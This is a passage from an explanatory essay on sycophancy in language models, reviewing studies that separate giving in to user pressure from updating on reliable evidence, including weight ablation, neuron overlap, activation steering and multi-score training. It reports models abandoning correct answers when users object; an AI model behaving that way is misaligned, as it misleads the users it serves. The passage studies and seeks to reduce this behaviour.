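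The table's other rows show that resistance training made Llama-3.1 both firmer and more open to evidence on the little-known people and places. On the true-or-false claims, training it both to resist pressure and to accept correction kept most of the gain in resistance without any loss of updating. So the trade-off is common but not inevitable, and it depends a good deal on what else the developers reward.

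### What the two behaviours share

More capable models seem to show a similar trade-off. Shapira and colleagues compared how often a model adopts an answer when the user suggests it and when a source described as trustworthy does. Claude Opus 5 followed the user less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% compared with 78%), but it also followed the trustworthy source less often (27% compared with 98%), even though half of the suggestions were right.

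These figures don't settle whether Opus 5 is merely stubborn. A model that is very confident in its answers should be harder for anyone to move, and its resistance may be justified. One could equally say that Sonnet 5 believes almost anything from a source that sounds respectable. The rate at which Sonnet 5 defers differs by 20 points between the source and the user, compared with only 6 for Opus 5, so Sonnet 5 is in one way more discriminating, even though it defers to users much more.

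To rule out differences in confidence between models as an explanation, Shapira and colleagues also tried to make individual models less sycophantic, for example by adding instructions about how to treat the user's views. When a model followed the user less, it also followed the trustworthy source less. The correlation between the two declines was 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for two open ones. The instructions mentioned only the user, but in most of these conversations the user reports what the source said, so a model told to discount the user might reasonably discount those reports too.

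They then looked for a common cause inside the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and setting one of them to zero shows what it contributes. Testing every weight separately would take too long, so they estimated the effect of removing a weight *w* as

−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*,

where ℓ is higher the less likely the model is to produce a given reply. A large positive value means that removing the weight should make the reply less likely. They averaged this over 512 replies in which the model had given way to a user. Half of these followed a doubt that named no alternative, such as a remark that the model's option didn't look right. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and from the rest set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero.

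Both models yielded less to pressure, including on new questions and under kinds of pressure that weren't used to choose the weights. They did about as well as before on tests of reading, knowledge and programming. They could also still learn the meanings of made-up labels from examples in a prompt, so they were still using what they read. But they had become less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was right and the model was wrong.

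Removing the weights weakened Llama's response to correct suggestions more than its response to misguided pressure, and did the opposite in Qwen. Measured in log-odds, the effect of a reliable source's correct suggestion on Llama fell by 53%, while the effect of a user's wrong suggestion fell by only 35%. The effect of a user's bare doubt about a right answer, which is closest to Mara's case, fell by only 11%. In Qwen, the effect of the correct suggestion fell by 25%, that of the wrong suggestion by 42%, and that of the bare doubt by 39%.

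Shapira and colleagues then repeated their selection of 1,000 weights using only replies in which the model had followed a reliable source. About a third of the weights were the same as before, far more than expected by chance given that the model has billions. But when they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% were the same. The two behaviours seem to share part of their mechanism, but not all of it.

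Ma and colleagues found even more overlap with another method. In each of their models, they identified the 50 neurons (small processing units) that contributed most to giving way on the misconceptions and the 50 that contributed most to accepting evidence. Between 32 and 45 neurons were on both lists. But they identified each set by comparing a conversation that had a second message with one that had none, so some of the shared neurons may just help a model read a reply and answer again. Comparing each conversation with one that contained a neutral second message would have helped to rule this out.

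Evidence about training also suggests that models can accept information from a prompt without giving in when a user objects. Yao and colleagues found that models already defer to claims in a prompt before they are trained as assistants, but rarely drop an answer when a user objects until after that training. If giving in to objections has a separate origin, developers may be able to remove that habit without making models ignore what they read.

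### Attempts to separate them

The simplest remedy, telling a model not to be swayed, can backfire. *SWAY* (2026) reports that such an instruction made a Llama model agree with users more and two Claude models disagree with users more. A prompt that led models through counterfactual reasoning reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in most cases, and the models still responded to real evidence. Mara could similarly ask herself whether the same frown would have made her doubt 4,370.

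Another approach is to reward the two behaviours separately. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single score for each reply does not distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that ignores the evidence in front of it. They instead train with a combination of five scores, for resisting pressure, keeping to the information provided, being consistent, not simply agreeing, and getting the facts right. This reduced the tendency to follow a hint about the answer by up to 17 points, although the training had included no such hints. The score for not agreeing is slightly risky, since users are often right, and much depends on how the other four scores balance it.

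Atwell and colleagues reward consistency with the model's own estimates, so they don't need to know the right answers. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on the cases in which it had come closest to Bayes' theorem, and taught it to give the same probability whether or not anyone had offered an opinion. This brought its answers closer to what its own estimates required. The extra weight it gave to users over third parties fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds, but largely because it now followed third parties much more. When they asked for each estimate five times instead of once, they found that training had increased the total effect of the user's opinion from 0.51 to 0.77. A related method, which showed the model two probabilities and rewarded the more consistent one, reduced the total effect on both measures.

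*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes another method, which intervenes while the model is answering. The model first labels which words in a conversation express pressure and which give relevant information. The method then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. Averaged over five models, this cut the rate at which they gave in to pressure by 18.8 percentage points more than the best rival method. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to revise their first answer when a conversation contained both a user's false claim and information that contradicted that answer.

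This method should work well when the pressure and the evidence are in different sentences. It is less clear what it should do when "I think" is followed by a good argument. And when a knowledgeable person disagrees without giving an argument, the disagreement is itself the evidence. A method that gave less weight to the manager's frown would help Mara if he frowned at everything, but mislead her if he was good at spotting mistakes.

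Ma and colleagues tried to change yielding and updating more directly. For each behaviour, they found the typical change in a model's internal activity, then pushed the activity along that direction or against it. Because the two directions were similar, they also tried removing from each the part it shared with the other. They called a result selective if yielding didn't rise and both forms of updating improved. Removing the shared part raised the number of selective results from 5 to 10 out of 36. In the best one for Llama-3.1, yielding fell by 9.4 points, while updating rose by 4.5 points for the plain note and 1.5 for the user's version. But the best result for Gemma came without removing the shared part. The researchers tested this method only on the misconceptions and describe the work as a preliminary exploration.

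These methods all try to change how much weight a model gives to what it hears, but it may also help to let the model look at the question again. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the wrong answers that models correct after a challenge and the right ones they abandon, and finds that the balance between them depends on how much a model can write before it answers. Models often fail to correct themselves without outside feedback, but an uninformative challenge can prompt them to do so if they have room to reason. The challenge gives them no reason to change the answer, but they may find one by working through the problem again, as Mara might if she went back to the invoices.
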